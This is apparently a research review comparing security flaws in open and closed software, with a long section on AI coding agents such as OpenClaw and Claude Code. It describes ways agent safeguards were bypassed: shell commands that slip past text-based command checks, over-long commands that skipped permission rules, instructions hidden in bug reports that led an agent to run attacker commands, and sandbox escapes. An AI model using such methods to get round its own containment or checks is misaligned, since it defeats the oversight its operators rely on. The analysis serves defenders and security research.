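The best-known argument for openness is Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", known as Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The security specialist Elias Levy replied in 2000 by asking whether anyone was reading the code.

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, measured how long flaws had survived in OpenBSD, an open operating system whose developers have long put security first. (Anderson and Moore's summary of their work names FreeBSD, a related system.) They searched old versions of the code to find when each of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 had entered. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first version studied, and half of those 87 took at least 961 days, about 2.6 years, to be found. The true figure is higher, because the calculation leaves out flaws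 that nobody had found by 2005 and counts time only from the release of version 2.3, even for older code. The developers had carried out an extensive security audit before version 2.2 and repaired numerous flaws, so many of the 87 had probably escaped expert readers who were looking for such mistakes.

Readers did make progress on OpenBSD's original flaws. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and a reliability model estimated that about two thirds had been found by the end. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how much effort people put into searching, so a loss of interest could explain some of the fall. Schryen, by contrast, found that flaws accumulated at a steady rate in 12 of the 17 packages. The two results may be compatible, because the decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, and most of Schryen's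 packages had been out for less than six years.

Later work supports the findings that flaws are discovered slowly and that security eventually improves. *Security bug lifetime* (2016) cites an analysis by Jon Corbet in which security flaws in the Linux kernel lasted roughly five years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. These studies cover only open software. Outsiders have a much harder time tracing when a flaw entered a closed program, so it is unclear whether 2.6 years is slow or fast compared with closed software.

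Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined Linus's law by counting the developers who had changed each file of an open program. In the Linux kernel, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known flaw as files with fewer developers, according to the 2009 abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list. Their 2010 replication added the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to have a flaw.

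This is weaker evidence against many eyes than it first appears, because the studies counted people who edited files, while Raymond's claim also covers people who read or test the code. Heavily edited files probably also contain more of the code that flaw hunters want to examine. Meneely reports in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that flawed kernel files had about 14 changes on average, compared with 4 for the others. Files with nine or more developers made up only 9.5 per cent of the flawed files, so crowding explains few of the flaws even if it causes some. In Raymond's favour, files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were more likely to have a flaw, perhaps because those groups weren't sharing what they knew.

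A 2014 study by Meneely and others came closer to testing the claim by counting reviewers. It covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 flaws from Chromium, the open project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have a flaw, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to have one when their reviewers had experience reviewing security fixes. Difficult files may simply attract more reviewers, but the result about experience suggests that a few skilled reviewers are more useful than a large group. The value of the testing that publication attracts depends on who does it as well as how many hours they spend.

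Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu 2026) has far more data than the earlier research, covering 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel. Intel introduced the most, about 11 per cent, roughly in proportion to its 8.4 per cent share of the changes. The paper recommends that developers keep long-term responsibility for code they write, so that bugs don't survive as long. All of this code is open, so the work doesn't change the older comparisons with closed software, but it adds to the evidence that the way people maintain code affects how long its flaws last.

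### Applying the results to agent software

Schryen's finding about vendors probably applies even more strongly to agents. There are only a handful of major coding agents, and their developers differ greatly in money, staff and release habits. If OpenClaw had more flaws than Claude Code, the cause could be openness or any other difference between a young open project and a large AI company. Schryen couldn't isolate the effect of closed code even with nine closed products from four vendors.

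The long lifetimes of flaws apply to the bottom layers of an agent's containment, such as the host's kernel. This is usually Linux, where flaws have lasted for years in public view. The newest layers are too young for that. OpenClaw is only about a year old, so a short median lifetime for flaws that began there would reflect the project's age, not show that its readers were unusually good at finding flaws.

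It is also hard to count on agent code improving as OpenBSD did. At the end of the study, at least 61 per cent of OpenBSD's code had stayed the same for seven and a half years, long enough for people to find most of the original flaws. An agent whose developers change it every day may never have a stable core of that size, though its sandbox layer might if they leave that part alone.

Early flaw counts for agents need particular caution. Smith (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the period from a program's release to its fourth published flaw, for both open and closed software, and found that factors outside the software had more influence than the software's own properties. Four of Schryen's packages went between 202 and 460 days before anyone published a flaw in them, while OpenClaw's many advisories came within its first few months. Much of that difference could be due to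 how many people were looking for flaws. Containment code may attract extra attention because of what it does. The OpenBSD version with the most reported flaws per line of new code added encryption and key-exchange software, and Ozment and Schechter suspected that this had attracted people looking for flaws.

Ransbotham's method would be hard to repeat for agents. A prompt injection can look like ordinary text, and an escape from a laptop's sandbox may produce no suspicious network traffic. The three-day gap was also measured when people wrote attack code by hand.

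AI-written code raises a problem that didn't arise in the older studies. In 2013, Meneely and colleagues traced 68 flaws in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that had introduced them. Those changes were on average more than twice as large as others, and a change was twice as likely to introduce a flaw when its author was new to the code. AI models can produce large changes quickly, and a model with no memory of earlier sessions is in one sense always new to the code, although it can read much of it before starting. The number of developers also becomes a poor measure of how many people have independently considered a file. Ten programmers who submit code from the same model appear as ten authors in the project's history, but they may all have accepted the same mistake, and another copy of the model may miss it in review.

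## Published flaws in open and closed agents

By 15 May 2026, OpenClaw had published 602 advisories in three and a half months. Claude Code had about 20 CVEs from the previous eight months. Most of the gap has explanations other than OpenClaw's code being open, so it is weaker evidence against open code than it looks.

### OpenClaw's advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April by the part of the program where the faulty operation happened. The early batch of 73 came from a coordinated audit, and 247 arrived after February. The February column below comes from an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories.

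| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 |
| Channel adapters | Receive messages from apps such as Telegram and Slack | 35 | 119 |
| Command check | Decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out file, browser and other actions | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | Separates commands from the host | 17 | 39 |
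| Plugins and skills | Add outside code and instructions | 7 | 28 |
| Everything else | | 5 | 17 |

The gateway and the channel adapters account for half of the April total. Many of their flaws concern who may give orders to the agent. In 13 of the early advisories, for example, an adapter recognised approved senders by a name that any user could change. The command check and the sandbox, which are containment code in the narrow sense, account for 116 advisories, about a quarter of the total.

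Of the 39 sandbox flaws, 16 were rated critical or high. OpenClaw had passed sandbox settings straight to Docker, the software that runs its containers, because its developers had never written a check for unsafe settings. One fix was therefore almost all new code, adding 691 lines and removing 6.

A second team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, downloaded all 602 advisories published by 15 May. They looked up each fix in OSV, a public vulnerability database, and saved the affected files as they were just before the fix. They dropped 130 advisories because they could not recover the fix, and 26 more because the fix changed no code that their tools could scan. The other 446 make up OpenClawBench, a benchmark for testing tools that search code for flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 12 of these flaws critical, 134 high, 250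 medium and 50 low. The most common type, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, in which a program lets someone do something they don't have permission to do.

Neither team counted advisories by who reported them. Suwansathit and colleagues mention only the first audit and a widening community of researchers after it, so readers can't tell how many of the finders were volunteers, professionals or people running AI tools.

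### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw's command check matches a command's text against its list, and the shell then interprets the same text under its own rules. Shells accept many spellings of the same instruction, and some programs exist mainly to start other programs. When the two interpretations differ, the machine runs a different command from the one the check approved.

Between 22 and 24 February the maintainers fixed three flaws of this kind, each with its own advisory. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command is enough to tell what it will do. Each fix closed one gap between the check and the shell, and researchers could still look for others. A single design decision can therefore produce dozens of advisories, which is one reason not to assume that 77 advisories represent 77 independent mistakes.

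*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the ShellSieve study, in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

One remedy is to start the approved program directly, without a shell to reinterpret the text. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) presents a prototype that interprets each command once and runs exactly what it approved. It let through none of 4,174 attack commands, but ten AI models working under it completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 when nothing checked their commands.

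### The record of closed agents

CVELogic's *claude code* page, which republishes data from the US National Vulnerability Database, lists 20 CVEs for Claude Code between September 2025 and early May 2026. Going by their summaries, seven are errors in judging the text of a command, seven let a project's files take effect before the user agreed to trust the project, and three involve symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

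Three flaws, one of them too recent for that list, let code escape from the sandbox itself.

| CVE | Published | Type of flaw | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25725 | 6 February 2026 | Unprotected settings file | 2.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-39861 | 21 April 2026 | Symbolic links leading out of the project folder | 2.1.64 |
| CVE-2026-55607 | 24 July 2026 | Confusion over links and repository folders | 2.1.163 |

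GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725*, *CVE-2026-39861* and *CVE-2026-55607* (all 2026) each credit a different researcher on HackerOne. Outside teams also found three of the trust flaws. Check Point Research disclosed two, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), and OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) credits the third to the HackerOne account cantina_xyz.

None of these people had official access to Claude Code's source. They may have read the compressed JavaScript that Anthropic used to ship, the sandbox runtime that it publishes, or a leaked copy, or they may just have tested the program. Keeping the source private did not stop capable outsiders from finding serious holes in the containment code, though we can't tell from the record how many more they would have found if they could have read the source.

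The published evidence on other agents is more limited. Rashidi confirmed a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Rashidi also describes the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, where contestants in the coding agent category demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor.

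Li comes closest to a like-for-like count by including only advisories for bypassed command approval. There were 171 between July 2025 and October 2026, of which 113 were in OpenClaw and 58 were spread over ten other agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Li doesn't split the 58 by product, so they can't be used to compare Codex CLI with Cursor, for example. But Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are open, as OpenClaw is, and each had at most 58 advisories, so openness alone can't explain OpenClaw's total.

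### Bad code or well-searched code

A long list of advisories can reflect either the quality of the code or how many people searched it, as can the gaps between flaws in Schryen's study. The two explanations give different expectations of what happens next.

| Evidence | If the code is bad | If people have searched it well |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws per line | High compared with code that got similar scrutiny | No higher than in code that got similar scrutiny |
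| Severity of new reports | Stays high | Falls |
| Types of flaw | The same mistakes return | Common mistakes become rare |
| Age of flaws when found | Old ones keep turning up | Mostly recent |
| Duplicate reports | Few | Many |

Flaws per line is the hardest of these measures to use. OpenClaw had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in early June, according to Zhang and colleagues, which works out to about one advisory for every 27 files. The files vary in length and include tests, and outsiders can't make the same calculation for a closed agent unless its source leaks. A better measure for this question would also count only containment code, and agents have very different amounts of it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, rates Codex's sandbox as the most serious and Gemini CLI's as much lighter, while OpenCode has no sandbox. OpenCode would therefore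 have no sandbox flaws to count, even though lacking a sandbox doesn't make it safer.

In February, 13 of the gateway's 40 advisories (about 33 per cent) were rated high severity. By April, 47 of 121 were, so 34 of the 81 newer advisories (about 42 per cent) were rated high. The maintainers may have changed how they rated flaws, but there is no sign here that researchers had run out of serious ones to find.

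New advisories arrived more slowly after the first rush. Researchers filed 12 or 13 a day in late February and about 5 a day from March to mid-April. Comparing the two teams' totals suggests between 4 and 5 a day over the following month. The slowdown could mean that flaws were getting harder to find or that people had moved on, but as with OpenBSD, nobody recorded how much effort went into the search.

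Some types of flaw were reported less often over time, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues split their benchmark at 1 April, with 229 advisories before that date and 217 from then on. Path traversal, in which a crafted file path reaches outside a permitted folder, fell from 24 cases to 7, and command injection fell from 20 to 10. Authorisation bypass, which involves errors in permissions, barely changed, from 40 to 37. People may have already found most of the simpler file-path mistakes.

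Zhang and colleagues also wrote search rules based on the earlier advisories and tested them on the later ones. With these rules added, the scanning tool CodeQL flagged an affected file in 75.1 per cent of the later cases, compared with 13.8 per cent with its standard security rules. This suggests that OpenClaw's developers kept making recognisable mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because any warning in an affected file counted as a success. When the team checked 50 warnings from OpenClaw's current code, 44 were false alarms, and rules that produce so many false alarms will sometimes flag the right file by chance.

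Flaws have also recurred in Claude Code, despite its private codebase and well-funded owner. In October 2025 Anthropic published a CVE because symbolic links could bypass a user's list of forbidden files. In February 2026 it published a CVE for another symbolic-link bypass of the same list, fixed in a later version.

The age of flaws is hard to judge in either program. OpenClaw is too new for this measure to be very informative, and most public entries for Claude Code name the version that fixed a flaw but not the one that introduced it. One exception, CVE-2026-55607, affected versions from 2.1.38 up to 2.1.163, a span of 125 version numbers, so it lasted through much development before the fix.

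Duplicate reports may be the most informative evidence of how many flaws an agent has, but also the least available. At Pwn2Own, several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that someone had already reported to the vendor. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second, and the same method works for flaws. If one group finds 50 flaws, a second finds 20, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 20 / 10 = 100. The true figure is probably higher, because both groups will find the easy flaws first. Vendors could make this estimate from their own records of duplicates, but outsiders usually see only the first report of each flaw.

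Both explanations probably apply to OpenClaw. Its sandbox lacked basic checks and its permission errors kept recurring, which suggests weak code. It also drew a lot of attention. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew from one contributor to more than 1,800 by late April and had over 360,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and Zhou, 2026) found 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned language-model components in open-source software from January 2025 to January 2026. OpenClaw alone had more than that in eleven weeks. Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of programming weakness in their sample, so researchers could search OpenClaw with techniques they already knew.

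### Why totals cannot rank open against closed

Differences in popularity and age make a direct comparison of OpenClaw with Claude Code unfair. OpenClaw became famous within weeks, when it still had no security response team. It also does more kinds of things. Its 119 channel advisories come from code that connects it to 15 messaging platforms, and a coding agent that runs in a terminal needs little such code.

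Developers also differ in what they consider worth an advisory. GitLab's list for OpenClaw includes a flaw in a script that only the project's maintainers run, and many flaws in optional plugins that a user may not have installed. Anthropic's threshold is sometimes low too. According to GitLab, it once issued an advisory because a warning did not make clear what the user was agreeing to. OpenClaw's maintainers describe command approvals as guardrails, not a security boundary, yet the project has published dozens of advisories about ways to bypass them. A vendor with the same view but a higher threshold for advisories could have treated those reports as ordinary bugs. The counts also omit flaws that developers fixed without announcing them, as Schryen's did.

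Bounties also affect the totals, because prizes attract researchers to some products and not others, and the rules determine which findings count. Pwn2Own accepted only flaws that an attacker could exploit during common use of the agent, and it excluded modes in which the user had turned permissions off. Its $40,000 prize therefore gave researchers no reason to look for other kinds of flaws.

The number of published flaws varies by source, even for one product. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVE records for Claude Code, while the same site's page under a slightly different spelling, *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities*, lists 26. GitLab's database includes an entry, *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), that only records a duplicate of another. By April, Li and colleagues had found just over 100 advisories and just over 10 CVEs for OpenClaw in public trackers, while Suwansathit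 and colleagues had 470 advisories. CVELogic listed 19 CVEs for Claude Code by the end of that month. Someone who counted only CVEs could easily have concluded that Claude Code, the closed agent, had the worse record.

Severity scores don't settle how open and closed agents compare, partly because sources can score the same flaw differently. GitLab gives CVE-2026-39861 the maximum score of 10, while CVELogic shows 7.7. The scores also don't measure harm, and none of Claude Code's CVEs is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

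Testing different agents on the same inputs avoids most of these problems. Li did this with the command checks of eight agents whose code was available to run. Under a policy meant to allow only reading, individual checks let through between 0.9 and 45.9 per cent of one set of 968 attack commands. Outsiders could inspect all eight agents, so this spread suggests that the design of a check matters far more than whether its source is public. Li had to leave out closed tools whose terms of use forbid automated benchmarking, so this method can't yet show whether closed agents do better.

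## What outsiders found when they could read closed agent code

Counts of published flaws can't show how much harder flaws are to find without the source code. Outsiders occasionally get to read code that its owner meant to keep private, and what they find provides rough evidence on this question. Two such cases involve AI agents: the accidental publication of Claude Code's source in March 2026 and a pair of security tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025.

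### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a 59.8 MB source map, a file that traces compressed code back to the original. Anyone who downloaded the package could recover about 512,000 lines of source. In *VibeGuard*, Xie (2026) blames a misconfigured packaging rule. Anthropic called the leak "human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). An early version of the program had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

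Copies spread on GitHub within hours. The news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's takedown requests briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, more than the company intended, and that Anthropic then largely withdrew them. The copies contained the whole permission system, including about 2,500 lines of code that apply 23 checks to every shell command.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
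|---|---|
| 31 March, about 04:23 UTC | The researcher Chaofan Shou announces the leak on X |
| 31 March, 21:13 UTC | Phoenix Security sends Anthropic its first finding |
| 1 April | Anthropic releases version 2.1.90 |
| 2 April | Adversa AI publishes a flaw in the permission rules |
| 4 April | Adversa AI adds that 2.1.90 has "seemingly fixed" it |
| 9 April | Anthropic releases version 2.1.98, with more repairs to the command checks |

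Adversa AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that Claude Code stopped enforcing a user's rules against particular commands when a command was very long. According to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, the search took a matter of hours, with help from the company's own AI agent. Anthropic had limited the check on long commands because analyzing them fully made the program freeze. By Adversa's account, the leaked code also contained a fix, a newer version of the check that applied the rules correctly at any length, but Anthropic had not switched it on in the version it gave customers.

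It is less clear when users received that fix. Adversa says the flaw was "seemingly" fixed in version 2.1.90 and quotes a phrase from the release notes. But Anthropic dates that version to the day before Adversa's post, and the phrase comes from a line about PowerShell, while the flaw was in the check for Bash, a different shell. The notes for 2.1.98 mention Bash rules that had weakened to a prompt, but they describe a narrower problem. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw in either release without describing it, but there is little public evidence for 2.1.90 beyond Adversa's tentative statement.

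Adversa reported no real attack that used the flaw. During its tests, the model itself refused some obviously malicious commands, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, though Adversa thought a better-disguised command could get through. Neither CVELogic nor Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists a CVE that matches the flaw, so its absence from the US catalogue of exploited flaws doesn't show whether attackers have used it.

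Phoenix Security, another security company, was quicker, but its findings are more doubtful. According to its *Claude Code Critical vulnerability*, the company used AI tools to find about 100 suspected flaws, then narrowed them to eight and finally to three, all command injection. It sent the first of these to Anthropic about 17 hours after Shou's post. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design, and closed another report as "Informative" because anyone able to exploit the flaw could already run code on the machine. Phoenix disagreed, because an attacker can sometimes control a program's settings through a project's files without being able to run code.

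All three findings have CVE numbers, but the US government's record of one, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, is labelled "Disputed". On 10 April Anthropic fixed a command injection flaw in what looks like the part of the program covered by the Phoenix report it had closed. If it was the same code, Phoenix had found something worth fixing, even if the two companies disagreed about how dangerous it was.

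### What people could already read

Before the leak, users already had the compressed JavaScript that Anthropic shipped through npm. It lacked the developers' comments and the full names of functions but contained all of the program's logic. The leak made this code easier to read.

*An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) describes how Adam Chester, a tester at the security company SpecterOps, found a flaw in Claude Code's permission check in only one evening, using the compressed code of version 2.0.25. The program shut itself down when Chester attached a debugging tool, but Chester easily got around this. The code was too scrambled to read from start to finish, so Chester searched it for recognisable pieces and soon found a list of permitted command patterns. Chester spent several hours on failed guesses based on that list before finding that the program had further pattern checks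 elsewhere. The work became much faster once Chester found the function that judged commands and could call it directly. Chester contacted Anthropic on 24 October 2025, and the company released a fix a week later.

One person's evening without the source may not have been longer than the hours Adversa spent with readable source and an AI agent. For this kind of flaw, L, the number of hours without the source that equal one hour with it, may therefore have been quite small. The comparison is very rough because the two searches were for different flaws and used different tools, and because people who spend an evening on a program and find nothing rarely write about it.

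Someone without the source could probably have found the flaw Adversa found. When a command was too long, Claude Code showed a prompt stating that it couldn't check all the parts individually. Anyone who saw that message might have wondered whether their rules still applied, and tested it. But they would have needed a reason to try such a command, and the leaked source provided one. In a code comment, the developers explained why they thought the limit was safe, and Adversa saw that their reasoning assumed a human would write the command.

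Comments like this may be the most useful part of readable source code to an attacker. VentureBeat reports that other comments in the leaked code described a known mismatch between two ways of reading commands and identified a pattern in the checks that attackers could once have exploited. The comments point directly to weaknesses that someone with only the compressed copy would have to rediscover.

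Leaked source also goes out of date. Chester had started from a blog post about an earlier exposure, probably the one in February 2025, but had to begin again because the program had changed so much. The 2026 copy will have gone out of date too, except where Anthropic has not changed the code. At least two later CVEs concern flaws that were already in version 2.1.88 and stayed in the program for dozens of releases.

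### IBM Research's penetration tests

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two penetration tests on unnamed proprietary agent products. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

The first product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The team received its code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the service to attack. They considered two attackers, one who could only open issues and comment on them, and one who could also change the repository. Either could make the assistant run commands of their choice on the company's servers.

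Several weaknesses combined to allow this. The assistant followed instructions hidden in parts of a bug report that GitHub doesn't display, so the person who approved the job might never see them. Its command check allowed some programs that could start others in lesser-known ways, the same general problem as in OpenClaw's check. The container also failed to confine the commands, because it could connect to outside servers and to internal storage that held copies of other repositories.

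The second product was a platform on which customers built their own chat agents, and the attacker was an ordinary customer. The platform deliberately let customers run any Python code, because its developers expected them to add safeguards before using their agents for real work. The team therefore tested how well the container isolated that code. The container did not limit outgoing connections and placed few limits on requests to the kernel. The team also found certificates and internal addresses that should not have been there. Files persisted between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

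Eykholt and colleagues mention code access only for the first test. They write in a footnote that this access "was not required for the penetration test, but accelerated the analysis", and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information by interacting with the assistant. They don't quantify the time saved, and nobody repeated the test without the code.

The remark is still believable, given how much the assistant revealed. When an attack failed, the assistant explained in its replies what had happened, and an attacker could practise on their own repository before approaching anyone else's. According to Swire, repeated attempts of this kind soon expose a hidden defence. The assistant's file-browsing tools also resembled those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, so an outsider could have guessed part of the design. On the second product, a customer could run code inside the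 container and look around.

Some of the worst problems were mistaken assumptions, which an attacker can test without reading any code. The assistant's developers assumed that a user who tagged an issue for the assistant had consented to anything it did. They also relied on the company's existing cloud systems to contain the assistant, but those systems' monitoring did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

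Eykholt and colleagues conclude that proprietary agents have weaknesses similar to those of open-source ones, despite stricter development and review. That is convincing for these two products. They also reviewed OpenClaw's design and found a denial-of-service flaw, but they didn't run a matching penetration test on it. The comparison therefore can't show whether closed agents have fewer flaws. Most of the flaws, like the findings from the Claude Code leak, concerned permission checks and container set-up. Finding a subtle memory error in an isolation engine would be a harder test of what an outsider can do without the source.

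### Counting reports before and after the leak

Neither case has a comparison group, so nobody knows what Adversa and Phoenix would have found in the same few days with only the compressed program. The publicity from the leak probably drew in people who would not otherwise have examined Claude Code, and security companies had a commercial reason to connect their findings to the story. Attackers who used the source to find a flaw would have kept quiet about it, so the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that there were none.

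A count of flaws reported before and after the leak would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one. A rough count from public CVE records shows no surge. CVELogic lists ten CVEs for Claude Code in the four months before the leak. Adding entries from Vuln.today and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) gives at least eight in the four months after.

| CVEs published after the leak | Published in 2026 | Fixed in version | Possible role of the leak |
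|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35020, 35021 and 35022 | 6 April | No fixed version listed | Phoenix found them in the leaked source |
| CVE-2026-35603 | 17 April | 2.1.75 | None, fixed before the leak |
| CVE-2026-39861 | 21 April | 2.1.64 | None, fixed before the leak |
| CVE-2026-40068 | 5 May | 2.1.84 | None, fixed before the leak |
| CVE-2026-46406 | 29 June | 2.1.128 | Possible, present in the leaked version |
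| CVE-2026-55607 | June or July | 2.1.163 | Possible, present in the leaked version |

Anthropic had already fixed three of the eight by the time of the leak, so a count by publication date would wrongly credit the leak with their discovery. The ten earlier ones were also unevenly spread, and seven appeared in a single week of February. With numbers this small, even a real change in the rate of discovery could easily go unnoticed.

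CVE lists also omit many repairs. Version 2.1.98 alone fixed six gaps in the checks on shell commands, including one that could lead to arbitrary code execution, according to Anthropic's notes. None of the six matches an entry on these lists. Readers of the leaked source may have reported some of them, or Anthropic may have found them itself, in a review prompted by the leak or during ordinary work.

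A better count would use the date each report reached Anthropic and include flaws that never received a CVE. It would cover only code already in version 2.1.88, because the leak exposed nothing written later and Anthropic began shipping a native binary on 17 April. Only Anthropic has the records to do this.

The count alone still wouldn't separate the effect of readable source from that of greater attention. Claude Code's sandbox runtime could help, because Anthropic had already published its source. The leak made the runtime more prominent but no easier to read. Suppose monthly reports tripled for the formerly closed parts of the program and doubled for the runtime. If publicity had raised m, the multiple by which outsiders increase the total hours of testing, equally for both, it would explain the doubling, and readable source would account for the remaining factor of 1.5. In practice the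 closed parts probably attracted more of the new interest, so 1.5 would be too high. Reports from the same months for a closed agent that didn't leak, such as Cursor, would show how much of the rise came from better AI tools for finding flaws.

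## AI searches for unknown flaws, and whether closing code still protects it

Adversa and Phoenix both used AI tools to search Claude Code's leaked source. Such tools make hours of searching cheap for both testers and attackers. They may also lower L, the number of hours of searching without the source that equal one hour with it, because models can work through compiled programs that most people find almost unreadable.

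### How an AI search works

A large program is too long for a model to examine closely all at once, so a search usually starts by dividing it up. Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, has a model look for flaws separately in each of hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that respond to users' requests. When the model reports a possible flaw, an agent tries to prove it exists by writing a test that fails on a full working copy of the forum. Staff review only flaws proved this way, along with a draft fix.

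Models propose many flaws that don't exist, so the testing step saves people a lot of work. Niels Provos, a security specialist who has worked at Google and Stripe, describes a more flexible search in a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. One agent directs the others by reading a journal of what they have tried and deciding which specialist agent to send next. It doesn't read the code itself.

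An early version of this search found a flaw in OpenBSD that Anthropic had already announced as a discovery by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The search couldn't run OpenBSD to confirm the flaw, so Provos manually guided a model through that step. He knew the code well because he had added the flaw himself, by mistake, in November 1998. The flaw went unnoticed for the rest of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for about 20 years after that.

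An improved version found new flaws in four widely used open-source projects, for $30 to $150 per medium-sized codebase. Provos found one of them, an 18-year-old flaw, with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A company therefore can't keep this kind of search from attackers by restricting access to its strongest model. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Provos wanted a working attack to judge how serious the flaw was, a commercial model refused to finish it.

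### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Anthropic searches widely used open-source software for flaws and publishes a running count. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 per cent real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 as far as Anthropic knew.

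The 94.2 per cent may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. That figure also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In April 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms Mythos produced before people filtered its output. The ledger still doesn't include that number. Of the flaws reported, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those reports are probably wrong.

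About 12 per cent of the reported flaws had a patch in November, twice the share in May. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quoted the count at the time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
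| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The November share understates how many of these flaws maintainers will eventually fix. At least two thirds of the reports were less than six months old, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a lagging indicator. Maintainers will never patch false alarms or real flaws they consider unimportant, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

However, slow paperwork on recent reports can't be the whole explanation. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, only 39 per cent of those flaws would have had a patch after more than five months. The share could be somewhat higher if some of the 1,596 were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November update stopped counting many reports because they were duplicates.

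In June the security company VulnCheck criticised the ledger for showing only 27 fixed flaws, and for leaving out the one CVE that Anthropic had named when it announced its programme. The list now has that CVE and dozens of others. Several concern software that confines agents:

- Firecracker had an out-of-bounds write, an error in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. It was rated high.
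- The container runtime runc had a flaw in how it followed links, rated medium, that could let a container image write to the host's files.
- The Linux kernel had two memory errors, both rated high, that could give an ordinary user control of the machine.

The list suggests that years of public scrutiny had removed fewer flaws from these engines than expected for their age. AI found serious flaws in them even though they are among the most widely read parts of the code that contains an agent.

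The ledger can't show whether closed programs are more secure, because it counts only open-source projects. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed software only where the company has permission to search.

### Searching without the source

In the most direct comparison, *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents looked for the same 132 real flaws with and without source code. All were business-logic flaws, in which a program carries out a normal operation but breaks its own rules about who may do what. OpenClaw's authorisation bypasses are similar. Without the source, an agent could only use the running application, as a customer of a hosted service would. Each agent had one attempt per flaw in each setting, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5.

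| Model | Flaws found without source | Flaws found with source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| All six | 11.1% | 18.1% |

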